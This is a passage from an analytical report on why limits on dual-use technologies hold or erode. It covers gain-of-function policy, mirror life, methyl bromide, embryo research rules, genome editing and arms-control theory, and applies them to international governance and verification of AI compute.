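The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that paused funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a new policy within 120 days. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist and longtime critic of this research, called the order a "major step", but others were disappointed that it didn't ban the funding at once, as Reason (2025) reported. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, said the definition could ban all virology. Biosafety Now's *Sun goes down on dangerous Gain of Folly research* replies that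 these experiments are a tiny part of research on infectious diseases.

The NIH soon had to apply the definition to real grants, and it suspended 40 experiments. ASM (2025), formerly the American Society for Microbiology, protested on behalf of 40 organisations that some of the suspended research had long been considered essential to public health.

The new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), arrived in July 2026, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for any experiment that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment, and recreating an extinct agent.

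These are almost the same seven effects as in the 2012 policy. But that policy required a review of such work on 15 named agents, while the new one forbids it for any harmful biological agent. The new policy replaces the list with something closer to the chemical treaty's general definition, but it depends on the work's likely result rather than its purpose.

Researchers must therefore predict an experiment's result before running it. If an experiment "could potentially" produce one of the outcomes, it may still get funding after an independent panel confirms that it isn't in the forbidden group. The policy defines potential as a "non-trivial likelihood" but gives no numbers. If experts put the chance of a dangerous result at 10%, one panel might call that substantial and another only non-trivial. ASM (2026) calls the distinction ambiguous and points to the high penalties. An institution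 that breaks the rules can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years, which gives a cautious university a good reason to stop borderline work.

The policy has several exemptions:

- It doesn't prohibit the development of essential medical products or defences against biological weapons.
- Purely computational work stays legal unless it involves a country, institution or person on a list of concern, though the policy applies once someone proposes to make the organism.
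- The funding ban doesn't reach privately funded research. Institutions that take federal money must still check all their life-science research against the definitions.

Critics disagree about whether the policy goes too far. *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (Wain-Hobson, 2026) welcomes it, including the case-by-case review of grey areas, because no list could cover everything biologists might try. Gronvall thinks the government intends to discourage research on infectious diseases in general. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has campaigned for stricter controls, as saying that agencies could make the policy anything from "too permissive to too restrictive". Lipsitch's view seems the most reasonable for now, because the same wording could cover a handful of projects or a large part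 of virology, depending on how the panel interprets it.

Agencies had until 17 November 2026 to explain how they would apply the policy. A week later, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, still had no NIH guidance on it, and the research the NIH had paused remained on hold. The NIH did issue guidance that month on buying synthetic DNA and RNA. From July 2027, the researchers it funds must buy them only from suppliers that follow national screening rules. Suppliers can check orders and customers without predicting how an experiment will turn out.

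### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses one form of each almost exclusively. Proteins consist of "left-handed" building blocks, and DNA contains a "right-handed" sugar. A mirror-image bacterium, which nobody has made, would use the opposite form of each.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should try to create mirror bacteria without strong evidence that it would be safe. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. Some of the scientists had previously hoped to create mirror organisms themselves. They estimated that the ability to do so was at least a decade away, according to The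 Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

Scientists who warned against creating mirror bacteria proposed leaving research on mirror-image molecules unrestricted. Such molecules could make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly and the immune system tends to ignore them. A mirror drug can't reproduce, so an accident with one would be limited to the amount someone had made, whereas a mirror bacterium could multiply and spread. The line between them follows a real difference in danger, and patients can have the drugs without anyone building the organism. Technical separability is therefore high, much as it is for medical isotopes.

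The line becomes less clear as the molecules get more complex. Ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins, are the hardest case. Ting Zhu's laboratory at Westlake University in China has made large mirror-image enzymes and worked towards a mirror ribosome. A mirror ribosome could make mirror proteins for medicine efficiently, but it would also bring a mirror cell closer. Banning only the finished organism keeps all this work legal, but may leave little time to react if someone decides to take the last steps. Extending the ban to mirror ribosomes would give more warning but block more useful research.

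The size of the danger is also uncertain. British government advisers have noted that a mirror bacterium's reversed structure might help it evade immune systems but also make it less able to infect ordinary cells, according to KZ24 News, a Russian-language site.

Even so, official bodies have moved quickly, given that the technology doesn't exist. In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror life. In 2026 the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers warned that the consequences could be catastrophic, and the research organisation RAND published a strategy to prevent its creation anywhere in the world. The American policy of July 2026 goes beyond advice, with a footnote that adds the creation of mirror organisms to the research the government will not fund. The footnote does not mention mirror molecules.

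Agreement has been easier on mirror life than on bird flu, partly because no laboratory has to give up existing work on mirror organisms and no patients depend on them. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea. But the American ban covers only federal funding, and neither UNESCO's committee nor the UN's advisers can stop a private laboratory.

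## What happens to a limit once people see the benefits beyond it?

Nobody depended on mirror bacteria when scientists agreed not to make them. A limit is harder to keep once people can see what they would gain by crossing it. Some limits have failed at that point, but others have held or even become stricter.

### How limits loosen

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, the British historian of science David Collingridge argued that a government can easily change a technology's course while it is new, but doesn't yet know which changes to make. By the time the harm is obvious, companies have built factories and customers depend on the product, so change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that waiting is hard to avoid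 because a technology's effects only become evident once people deploy it widely. Collingridge advised choosing technologies and decisions that are easy to reverse.

When a government limits a technology early, most of the benefits it gives up are not yet visible, so the limit is easy to agree on. That agreement is weak evidence that people will still accept the limit once the benefits are real.

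A limit can also loosen gradually through function creep, when a system is extended beyond its original purpose. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as a change in a data-processing system's proper activity that is hard to notice but transforms the system, which gives people reason to contest it. For example, a minister in Singapore said in 2020 that the government would use data from its Covid app only to trace contacts. In January 2021 the government admitted that police could demand the data for criminal investigations. After an outcry, parliament limited police use to seven kinds of serious crime, which was less than their existing powers allowed but more than the minister had promised. An essay from the AI Now Institute argues that such changes shouldn't be treated as exceptions, because the ability to take on new functions is a core feature of these systems.

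Exemptions can create a lobby for keeping them. A farmer who may keep using a banned chemical has less reason to pay for an alternative and gains a lot from each extra year, while the harm is spread thinly across everybody else. Rivals who ignore a limit also make it harder for others to obey, because a laboratory that stops its work may lose the discovery to a rival without preventing it.

People can keep the wording of a limit but change what counts as a permitted use, as India did when it called its 1974 nuclear test a peaceful explosion. Some AI companies have instead rewritten their bans on military use to allow defence work.

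### What keeps a limit in place

A good substitute can remove the reason to cross a limit. Hospitals had no reason to defend the use of highly enriched uranium once producers could make the same medical isotope without it. An industry built on a permitted use may also defend the limit, if it fears that a scandal over a prohibited use would bring stricter rules for everyone.

Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, adds two more reasons from his work at AI Impacts. Regulators get blamed when something they approve goes wrong but get little credit when it goes well, so they tend to be cautious. Limiting the use of a technology also slows its development, since engineers normally learn to make things cheaper and safer by building more of them, and so the forbidden option stays unattractive. Korzekwa thinks this happened to American nuclear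 power, whose construction costs began to rise around 1970 after falling for years.

### Methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests, weeds and fungi before they plant. It is poisonous to people. It also damages the ozone layer, so a treaty, the Montreal Protocol, required developed countries to stop producing and importing it by 1 January 2005, and developing countries by 1 January 2015. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat lists three exemptions: making other chemicals from it, "critical" uses, and fumigating goods for quarantine or before shipment.

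To get a critical-use exemption, a government has to show that losing the gas would cause "significant market disruption" and that users have no feasible alternative, according to EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*. An expert committee reviews the request and can recommend a smaller amount before the treaty's members decide. Each approval covers a stated tonnage for a particular use and year.

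The exemption system began badly. In 2003 and 2004, the United States could produce and import methyl bromide at 30% of its 1991 level. In the first year of the ban, exemptions raised that allowance to 37%, or about 9,400 tonnes, according to Pesticide Action Network's *U.S. Muscles Montreal Protocol on MB Limits* (2004). Growers' lobbying appeared to have caused the increase.

The exemptions then shrank to almost nothing. The figures below are from *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) by TEAP, the treaty's expert panel.

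| Year | Tonnes approved, developed countries | Tonnes approved, developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,050 | Ban not yet in force |
| 2008 | 6,990 | Ban not yet in force |
| 2011 | 2,343 | Ban not yet in force |
| 2014 | 484 | Ban not yet in force |
| 2015 | 412 | 333 |
| 2016 | 270 | 388 |
| 2017 | 35 | 255 |
| 2019 | 34 | 82 |
| 2022 | 34 | 10 |
| 2023 | 34 | 19 |
| 2024 | 4 | 0 |

Governments submitted more than 140 requests for critical-use exemptions for 2005. For 2025, only Canada submitted one, for 2.85 tonnes to treat a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island. The United States, which held about 60% of the tonnage exempted for 2005, has had no critical-use exemption since 2016.

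Annual review helped, but it doesn't seem to have been enough where growers had no substitutes. Most could switch to other fumigants, or to methods such as steam, grafting and growing plants without soil. Where they couldn't, the exemptions barely changed. Australia's stayed between 29 and 31 tonnes from 2014 to 2023, and Canada's was exactly 5.261 tonnes every year from 2015 to 2020. The Canadian nursery couldn't switch partly because the island's government refused the main replacement fumigants to protect groundwater.

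The table also shows only the amounts governments approved, and growers could use old stocks after the ban. American companies held nearly 13,000 tonnes in 2004. TEAP suspects that about 1,000 tonnes of unreported stocks may remain worldwide, more than 250 times the 2024 exemption.

The quarantine exemption for methyl bromide has no cap and no expiry date. Countries must report how much they use, but the phase-out schedule doesn't apply, as UNEP's *Methyl bromide* explains. More than 20 years after the ban began in developed countries, TEAP's *Progress Report* (2026) still has sections on trends in quarantine consumption and on possible replacements, including irradiation and stripping the bark from timber.

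Caps and yearly reviews may not explain the whole difference. The chemical and the treaty were the same, but quarantine is a different kind of demand. The importing country often decides how to treat a shipment, so an exporter can't switch treatments alone, and one missed insect can start an infestation. Governments may have left quarantine uncapped because they expected the chemical to be hard to replace there. If so, the missing cap is partly a result of that difficulty.

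### The 14-day limit on embryo research

In 1984 a British committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed letting scientists study human embryos in the laboratory for up to 14 days. Parliament made the limit law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it. Researchers must stop at 14 days or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first. The streak is a band of cells that marks the future head-to-tail axis, and after it forms, an embryo can no longer normally split into twins. Warnock also had a practical reason for choosing a number. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her as saying that "everyone can count up to 14".

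*Science, ethics and the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (Devaney, 2025) calls the rule remarkable for lasting well over three decades. For most of that time it stopped nobody, because laboratories couldn't keep embryos alive for two weeks. The limit has faced a real test only since 2016, when teams in Britain and the United States reached 12 to 13 days and ended their experiments to stay within it. Scientists now destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British research body that is reviewing the rule.

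Pressure to extend the 14-day limit on embryo research grew soon after laboratories came close to reaching it. In 2021, the main international society for stem cell research dropped its blanket ban on longer experiments. Bristows' *Human embryo research* reports that the Health Council of the Netherlands has recommended a 28-day limit. Britain's fertility regulator, the HFEA, reached the same conclusion in November 2024, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. Researchers hope to learn more about miscarriage and congenital disorders from longer experiments. The HFEA acknowledges that opponents include people who reject all embryo research and some who accept it but think scientists should first learn more from the 14 days they already have. In June 2026, the British limit was still 14 days.

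Researchers can now get around part of the problem by growing stem cells into structures that resemble embryos, without an egg or sperm. By 2023 some of these models looked like embryos about two weeks old. British law doesn't count them as embryos, so the 14-day limit doesn't apply. The models could reduce the pressure to change the rule by giving researchers a substitute. But if they become close enough to real embryos, the rule will cover less and less of the research it was meant to control.

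### Mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry 37 genes of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in these genes can cause fatal diseases. British doctors use a technique in which they fertilise the mother's egg and a donor's egg, then replace the nuclear DNA in the donor's egg with the parents'. The baby gets its nuclear DNA from its parents and nearly all its mitochondria from the donor. A daughter can pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children, so the change is heritable.

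Britain bans heritable changes to human DNA, but in 2015 Parliament made an exception for serious mitochondrial disease. The government had already adopted a working definition of "genetic modification" that covered only the DNA in the nucleus, which let ministers say that the treatment wasn't genetic modification. Critics reasonably called this a redefinition, but Parliament did debate and vote on the exception itself.

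The exception has stayed narrow so far. Only one clinic, in Newcastle, has a licence, and the HFEA must approve each patient, which it can do only if the family has no other option. It had approved 35 patients by 1 July 2025, or about five a year since the first cases in 2018. The HFEA says 25 of them had been through the procedure, while BioNews' *Mitochondrial donation* counts 19 women whose eggs the clinic had used. According to Newcastle Hospitals, seven women had given birth to eight babies, including a pair of twins, and none of the babies showed signs of mitochondrial disease.

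This exception would most obviously grow to cover infertility, which affects far more couples. Doctors in Ukraine and Greece have already used similar techniques to treat it, but Britain hasn't followed, which is some evidence that case-by-case approval works. The low numbers also reflect how rare these diseases are, and some women at risk can instead use embryo testing, which lets doctors pick an embryo with few faulty mitochondria.

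Outsiders had little information to check the programme against in its early years. The Guardian reported in 2023 that some babies had been born, but the clinic didn't publish detailed results until July 2025. The Center for Genetics and Society's *UK Researchers Announce Eight Babies Born Through Three-Person IVF, but Questions Remain* points out this delay. Australia is preparing its own trial for the same diseases.

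### Heritable genome editing

Doctors are allowed to edit a patient's own genes, and since 2023 they have been able to treat sickle-cell disease this way. The patient's children don't inherit the change. Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo is illegal in most countries that have rules on it, and none has approved it as a treatment.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, and China later made such work a specific crime. The breach led to tighter rules, partly because almost no scientists defended it. The experiment also offered the girls little benefit, since doctors already had safer ways to prevent HIV infection. A breach that cured a child of a fatal disease might have led to looser rules.

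The next challenge came from three start-ups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, which were exploring embryo editing by 2025 (Undark, 2026). *Start-ups reignite debate over CRISPR embryo editing* (Palmgren, 2025) reports that Manhattan Genomics and Preventive planned to use newer editing tools but hadn't named the diseases they would target. Bootstrap Bio stopped work in late 2025, and Manhattan Genomics shut down in March 2026. The companies blamed money and internal conflict, according to a WIRED report reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society. The ban may have made fundraising harder, but neither failure shows that the ban would have stopped a well-funded company.

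Some of the strongest opposition to heritable editing comes from people who work on the permitted uses of gene editing. In May 2025 three organisations that promote cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing (Foong, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*, 2025). That November they responded to the start-ups by repeating the call and rejecting the claim that the technology was ready (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025). One of the three represents companies that develop gene therapies. These companies have a commercial motive as well as an ethical one, because the death of a teenage volunteer in 1999 set their field back for years.

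Embryo testing also weakens the medical case for editing. Most couples at risk of passing on a serious genetic disease can have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. But testing can't provide a trait that neither parent carries, so it is a poor substitute for people who want to enhance their children. If demand for enhancement grows, the limit on editing will be less secure than it is now.

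### Erosion or justified revision?

Loosening a limit is sometimes justified. If a treatment turns out to be safer than doctors feared, keeping the old rule hurts patients needlessly. One way to tell a justified revision from erosion is to ask whether the new facts affect the original reason for the limit.

Mitochondrial donation in the UK looks mostly like a case of revision. Safety was a central worry, and an expert panel assessed the evidence in 2011, 2013 and 2014, before Parliament voted. The panel met again before the regulator would accept licence applications, according to BioNews' *Healthy children born after mitochondrial donation in the UK*. These reviews couldn't resolve the objection some people have to any heritable change, but they addressed safety, which most of the debate was about.

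The extra methyl bromide allowed in the United States in 2005 was closer to an erosion of the limit. Growers had argued that stopping would cost too much, an objection that was foreseeable when governments agreed to the ban. Nobody had discovered that the gas was less harmful to the ozone layer than previously thought. The limit was later largely restored because approvals under the exemption system expired.

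The embryo limit is harder to classify. Scientists can now grow embryos for longer, which makes research beyond day 14 more valuable but is not evidence about the moral status of an embryo on day 15. For somebody who thinks 14 days marks a moral boundary, the new techniques only increase the temptation to cross it. If the limit was instead a compromise between respect for embryos and the value of research, as Warnock's remark about counting suggests, then a change in that value is a legitimate reason to reconsider it. But the same reasoning could justify moving a 28-day limit as soon as laboratories reach it, so any new limit needs a reason that will still apply then.

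### Which design features went with limits that held?

| Limit | Control on each exception | Substitute | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methyl bromide, critical uses | Tonnage cap, expires every year | Good for most crops | 16,050 tonnes in 2005, 4 in 2024 |
| Methyl bromide, quarantine | Reporting only | Partial | Exemption still open |
| 14-day embryo limit | No exceptions | Partial | Held, but regulators want 28 days |
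| Mitochondrial donation | Approval for each patient, one clinic | Embryo testing for some | 35 approvals by July 2025 |
| Heritable editing | No exceptions in most countries | Embryo testing for most couples | One major breach, then tighter rules |

The availability of substitutes is the best-supported explanation for whether a limit lasts, because it also explains why methyl bromide use fell quickly for most crops and stayed flat for a few. Exceptions were narrow in both places where governments tried approving them case by case. Clear numerical limits, such as 14 days or 5 tonnes, make a breach obvious but are also easy for campaigners to attack.

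An expiry date can strengthen or weaken a limit, depending on who has to act when it arrives. A strawberry grower whose exemption expires has to get a new one. The United States blocks clinical trials of heritable genome editing through a clause in its yearly spending laws, so supporters of that limit have to get it renewed every year. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped the clause, and the full committee restored it. Supporters of a ten-year moratorium would face the same problem in its final year.

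These cases can suggest explanations but can't show how often a feature works. There are only five, their features overlap, and they were chosen to show different outcomes. Even a random sample of this size would prove little. If four limits with a certain feature had all held, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 50%, since at that rate all four would hold about 6% of the time.

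AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody gave up a valuable technology because of harm to others. It leaves out cases in which people gave in, so the collection can show that restraint is possible but not how common it is.

Korzekwa discusses three cases: cooling the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere, nuclear power, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The potential benefits were huge, perhaps $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for cooling the planet. But he doubts that the cases show strong resistance to temptation, mainly because it isn't clear that anyone could have captured much of that value. For instance, a vaccine company might have saved thousands of lives by finishing two months earlier without earning much more.

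A fairer test would start with a complete list, such as every exemption in the major environmental treaties, and record how each was designed before looking at what happened to it. Even that list would miss limits that governments never adopted because opposition was too strong, and those would probably have been among the hardest to keep.

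## What makes separation easier in one technology than in another, and where does AI fall?

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines arms control using a complete list of 24 technologies with which states have armed themselves since the industrial revolution, rather than a few famous treaties. It analyzes what made it easy or hard for governments to limit the military form of each technology while leaving the civilian form alone.

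In their theory, each of two rival governments needs enough information to catch the other cheating, but the inspectors who collect it may also learn things that would help in a war. Two properties of a technology affect how serious this problem is.

### Distinguishability and integration

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the civilian form of a technology from the military one. It has four attributes:

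- Physical properties: a battleship has heavy guns and armour, and a cargo ship doesn't.
- Development: the two forms may need different factories and methods, or they may come off the same production line.
- Deployment: armed forces may keep or operate the military form in a recognisable way.
- Conversion speed: if it takes a long time to turn the civilian form into a weapon, other countries have longer to notice.

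The harder it is to distinguish a technology's beneficial uses from its risky ones, the more monitoring a government needs. Distinguishability is different from technical separability. A satellite launcher has low separability because engineers can rebuild it to carry a warhead, but other countries may still be able to tell whether a given rocket is a launcher or a missile.

Integration is how widely the economy and the armed forces use the technology. It depends on pervasiveness, which is how many different jobs the technology does, and on marginal cost, because cheap equipment spreads further. The higher the integration, the more secrets an inspection exposes. An inspector at a uranium enrichment plant learns little about the country's tanks and aircraft, but one looking for armed drones at a drone factory may also see how the country makes its unarmed military drones and pick up trade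 secrets about the commercial ones.

Several of the 24 technologies changed over time, so Vaynman and Volpe divided the full set into 29 episodes. The table lists their four predictions and tallies the cases they describe.

| Type of technology | Predicted obstacle to a treaty | Episodes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, narrowly used | Little | 2 | Limits agreed in both |
| Easy to distinguish, widely used | Inspections expose secrets, but states can often check from outside | 16 | Limits agreed in 13, imposed on defeated countries in 3 |
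| Hard to distinguish, narrowly used | States need close inspections, but can tolerate them | 6 | Limits agreed in 3 |
| Hard to distinguish, widely used | States need close inspections and can't tolerate them | 5 | Limits agreed in 1 |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last row the "dead zone". It contains cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The only agreement in this row is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The row above contains nuclear and chemical technology, early biotechnology, early firearms, early rockets and hypersonic vehicles.

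To code each episode, Vaynman and Volpe defined the technology, traced its history and rated its distinguishability as high or low. They rated military and civilian integration separately. Then they searched the records of negotiations for arguments about cheating and secrecy. They also checked their list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They gave an attribute more weight if it mattered more in a given case, instead of using a points system.

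### Rockets and satellites

Several technologies moved from one category to another, so they can be compared before and after the move. Rockets and satellites are especially useful examples because they moved in opposite directions at about the same time, and the same two governments negotiated over both.

In 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a modified R-7 intercontinental missile. The early American launchers were also adapted from missiles, and each country tested its missiles and space rockets at the same sites. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on the number of missiles. Each side would have had to declare its space-rocket factories, announce every launch and let observers examine the rocket beforehand, so that neither could hide missiles in its space programme. The Soviet Union refused the inspections, and the freeze failed.

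Around 1970 the designs of space launchers and missiles diverged. Space launchers grew larger, mostly kept using liquid fuel and stood for days on open pads at well-known sites. Missiles tended to use solid fuel, and crews kept them ready in hardened silos or on mobile launchers. American analysts could now tell them apart from a distance. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and it signed limits on long-range missiles with the Soviet Union in 1972 and 1979.

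Satellites were easier to tell apart by purpose in the 1960s, when most of them did one job. Spy satellites usually flew over the poles so that the whole Earth turned beneath their cameras. In 1969 an American analyst reported that outsiders could usually identify a Soviet spacecraft from public information. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit, and American officials accepted the ban without inspections because they trusted their own tracking to reveal a serious breach.

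In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union both built spacecraft that could manoeuvre and dock with others. A craft that can repair a satellite can also wreck it. Satellites also became part of ordinary military operations and of industries such as shipping. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was harmless but couldn't find an acceptable way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that the necessary inspections could reveal too much.

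The missile and anti-satellite talks overlapped in time, which makes the comparison between them more convincing. In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed missile limits while their anti-satellite talks were making no progress. In 1987 they agreed to intrusive inspections of shorter-range missiles but again failed to agree on anti-satellite weapons. Relations between the two governments were the same in both sets of talks, so they can't fully explain why only the missile talks succeeded.

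The proposed missile freeze might have failed even if everyone could have told the rockets apart. In 1964 the Soviet Union was behind in missiles and expected to catch up, which was reason enough to refuse a freeze. American officials also privately doubted their own proposal, because inspections might have revealed details of American warheads.

The change may not be permanent either. China and Iran have both launched satellites from mobile launchers, and in 2022 Iran tested a solid-fuel rocket meant to put satellites in orbit.

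### How strong is the evidence?

The table strongly suggests that governments are more likely to limit a technology when its military form is easy to recognise. They agreed or imposed limits in all 18 episodes where it was, and in only 4 of the other 11.

The evidence on integration is much weaker. Among technologies whose uses are hard to distinguish, limits emerged in 3 of the 6 narrowly used cases and 1 of the 5 widely used ones, which make up the dead zone. If the four limits had been spread at random across the 11 cases, at most one would have fallen in the dead zone about 35% of the time. The case for a dead zone therefore depends mostly on what negotiators said at the time, as in the anti-satellite talks.

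The finding also depends on how technologies are coded, which is debatable. Vaynman and Volpe count chemical technology as narrowly used because only specialised military units handle chemical weapons, although the chemical industry is widespread. If they had coded it by its civilian use, the Chemical Weapons Convention, with its thousands of industrial inspections, would be in the dead zone. The two groups would then have almost the same rate of agreement, 2 in 6 cases and 2 in 5.

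The theory is also hard to test, because Vaynman and Volpe can reasonably count either success or failure as support for it. The missile freeze failed in a category where the theory expects modest success, and they count it as support because the argument was about detection. The Biological Weapons Convention succeeded in the dead zone, and they count that as support too, because nobody can verify it.

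Vaynman and Volpe set politics aside to study the effect of technology when everything else is equal, so their results can't show how much a crisis, a change of leader or a shift in the balance of power would matter by comparison.

Finally, their list leaves out technologies that can't be a weapon or carry one by themselves, such as engines, electricity and computers. This was reasonable, because including them would have made the theory look better than it deserved. Most would fall in the dead zone and no treaty limits them, as the theory predicts, but often because governments had little wish to limit them. The same rule excludes AI, which mostly improves other equipment. Vaynman and Volpe still predict that military AI will fall in the dead zone, but they are extrapolating from a sample that contains nothing quite like it.

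### Where AI falls

AI has several parts, and some are much easier to observe than others.

| Part | Can outsiders find it? | Can they tell what it is for? | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Often, because few companies make them | No | Uranium, but without the radiation |
| Large data centres | Yes, from the buildings and power supply | Not from outside | Nuclear plants |
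| Model weights | Rarely, because they are files | Only partly, even with a copy | Samples of a germ |
| Algorithms | Only if someone publishes or leaks them | Rarely, because most are general | Published scientific methods |

The first two rows explain why so many proposals concentrate on computing power. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls for governments to be able to halt the largest training runs, and argues that computing power is a measurable input that developers can't do without. Regulators can also act on it before a dangerous model exists, whereas tests of a finished model may miss a danger that nobody thought to test for.

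Locating a data centre doesn't reveal what it is used for. In 1967 an American official made a similar point about nuclear plants, which intelligence agencies could often locate but couldn't understand without inspections. Countries accepted nuclear inspections partly because the plants were separate from everything else. A large AI data centre, by contrast, may train a commercial model, serve customers and analyse intelligence on the same chips. Vaynman and Volpe rate both semiconductors and high-performance computers as highly integrated, with military and civilian uses that are hard to distinguish.

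Model weights are even harder to account for. Nuclear accounting detects missing material, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. In this respect weights are more like germs, since one small sample is enough to grow more.

### When better monitoring means better spying

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that better technology for letting countries check more while seeing less could also make agreement harder. He imagines a deal in which the United States and China each declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it.

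To check that a training run stayed within its declared size, a monitor might ask how many chips the data centre has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are working on. The answers would also show how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power in a crisis, where its bottlenecks are and how its best laboratory trains a model.

Daley thinks this could start a loop:

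1. A country fears that monitors will learn too much, so it restricts the data they get.
2. With less data, the other country is less sure that it is complying.
3. Opponents of the deal use this doubt to demand stronger proof.
4. Stronger proof requires more intrusive monitoring, which makes the first country more afraid.

AI could speed up the loop from both directions. Software that can detect a hidden training run from incomplete data could also infer a laboratory's schedule from records that seemed harmless. A cautious government would have to consider what future systems might extract from the data it hands over today.

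Daley's third step has a clear precedent. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could say how often they might mistake an explosion for an earthquake, but measurement could not settle how much doubt was acceptable. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

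The full loop is still a hypothesis, because no such AI agreement exists. Nobody has shown that better software increases what monitors can infer by more than it reduces the data they need. Negotiators have also found ways out of similar loops. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, allowed very intrusive inspections but ended them after a set period.

The same treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told them apart without opening them. The two missiles carried different arrangements of warheads, which inspectors could distinguish with a neutron detector.

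Daley wants AI monitoring to have this property, which he calls filterability. Monitors should learn whether the inspected country is complying and as little else as possible, and that country should be able to check what they collected. He cites work that reduced leaks in six limited tasks, but says it is still conjecture whether this would work against a determined government.

Fujimoto and Benz are right that AI has no equivalent of the neutron detector for judging whether a model is dangerous, because experts don't yet agree on how to interpret what happens inside it. Checking how much computing a data centre has done is a narrower task, more like counting warheads.

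All this assumes that both countries want to be warned about each other's progress. Daley accepts that a country close to a decisive and lasting lead would have little reason to join.

### Are civilian and military AI inseparable?

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, makes a stronger claim than Daley. It compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions, including verification, entry barriers and the availability of substitutes, and finds AI the hardest to control on all eight. It calls civilian and military AI "completely inseparable" because both use the same models, training methods and hardware and differ only in where people deploy them. So a country couldn't stop military AI without stopping civilian AI, which would ruin its economy.

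The point about shared research is sound, because a better method for recognising objects in photographs will help a farmer count sheep and an army find tanks. But Ali Dasdan asserts the rest of the claim without testing it, and it has two problems.

A difference in deployment can be enough to separate two uses of a technology. Missiles and space launchers once used the same boosters, and outsiders learned to tell them apart largely by where and how each country kept them. AI systems on ordinary servers offer fewer clues, which makes their uses hard to distinguish but doesn't show that they are inseparable.

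Second, the older technologies were harder to separate than the comparison suggests. The centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material, which is why Vaynman and Volpe put nuclear technology among the hard cases. In the comparison, it counts as separable because inspectors can monitor enrichment levels. Countries still controlled nuclear technology fairly well, so if AI is equally hard to separate, that alone doesn't prove that control will fail.

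### Which parts of the nuclear analogy survive?

Researchers have drawn on nuclear history to study AI more than the similarity between the two technologies seems to justify. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. These works use nuclear history to discuss the early years of a powerful technology, rivalry between states, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation.

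The review also collects the standard objections:

- AI is a general-purpose technology, while a nuclear weapon has one main function.
- Software is harder to detect than uranium.
- AI changes faster than treaties and institutions can.
- Private companies lead its development, whereas governments built the bomb.
- Countries don't agree on the dangers of AI as they did after Hiroshima.

Sophia Hatz replies that the nuclear analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ. It provides concepts such as deterrence and examples of mistakes to avoid, such as the Baruch Plan, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Finding out why a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI is also useful.

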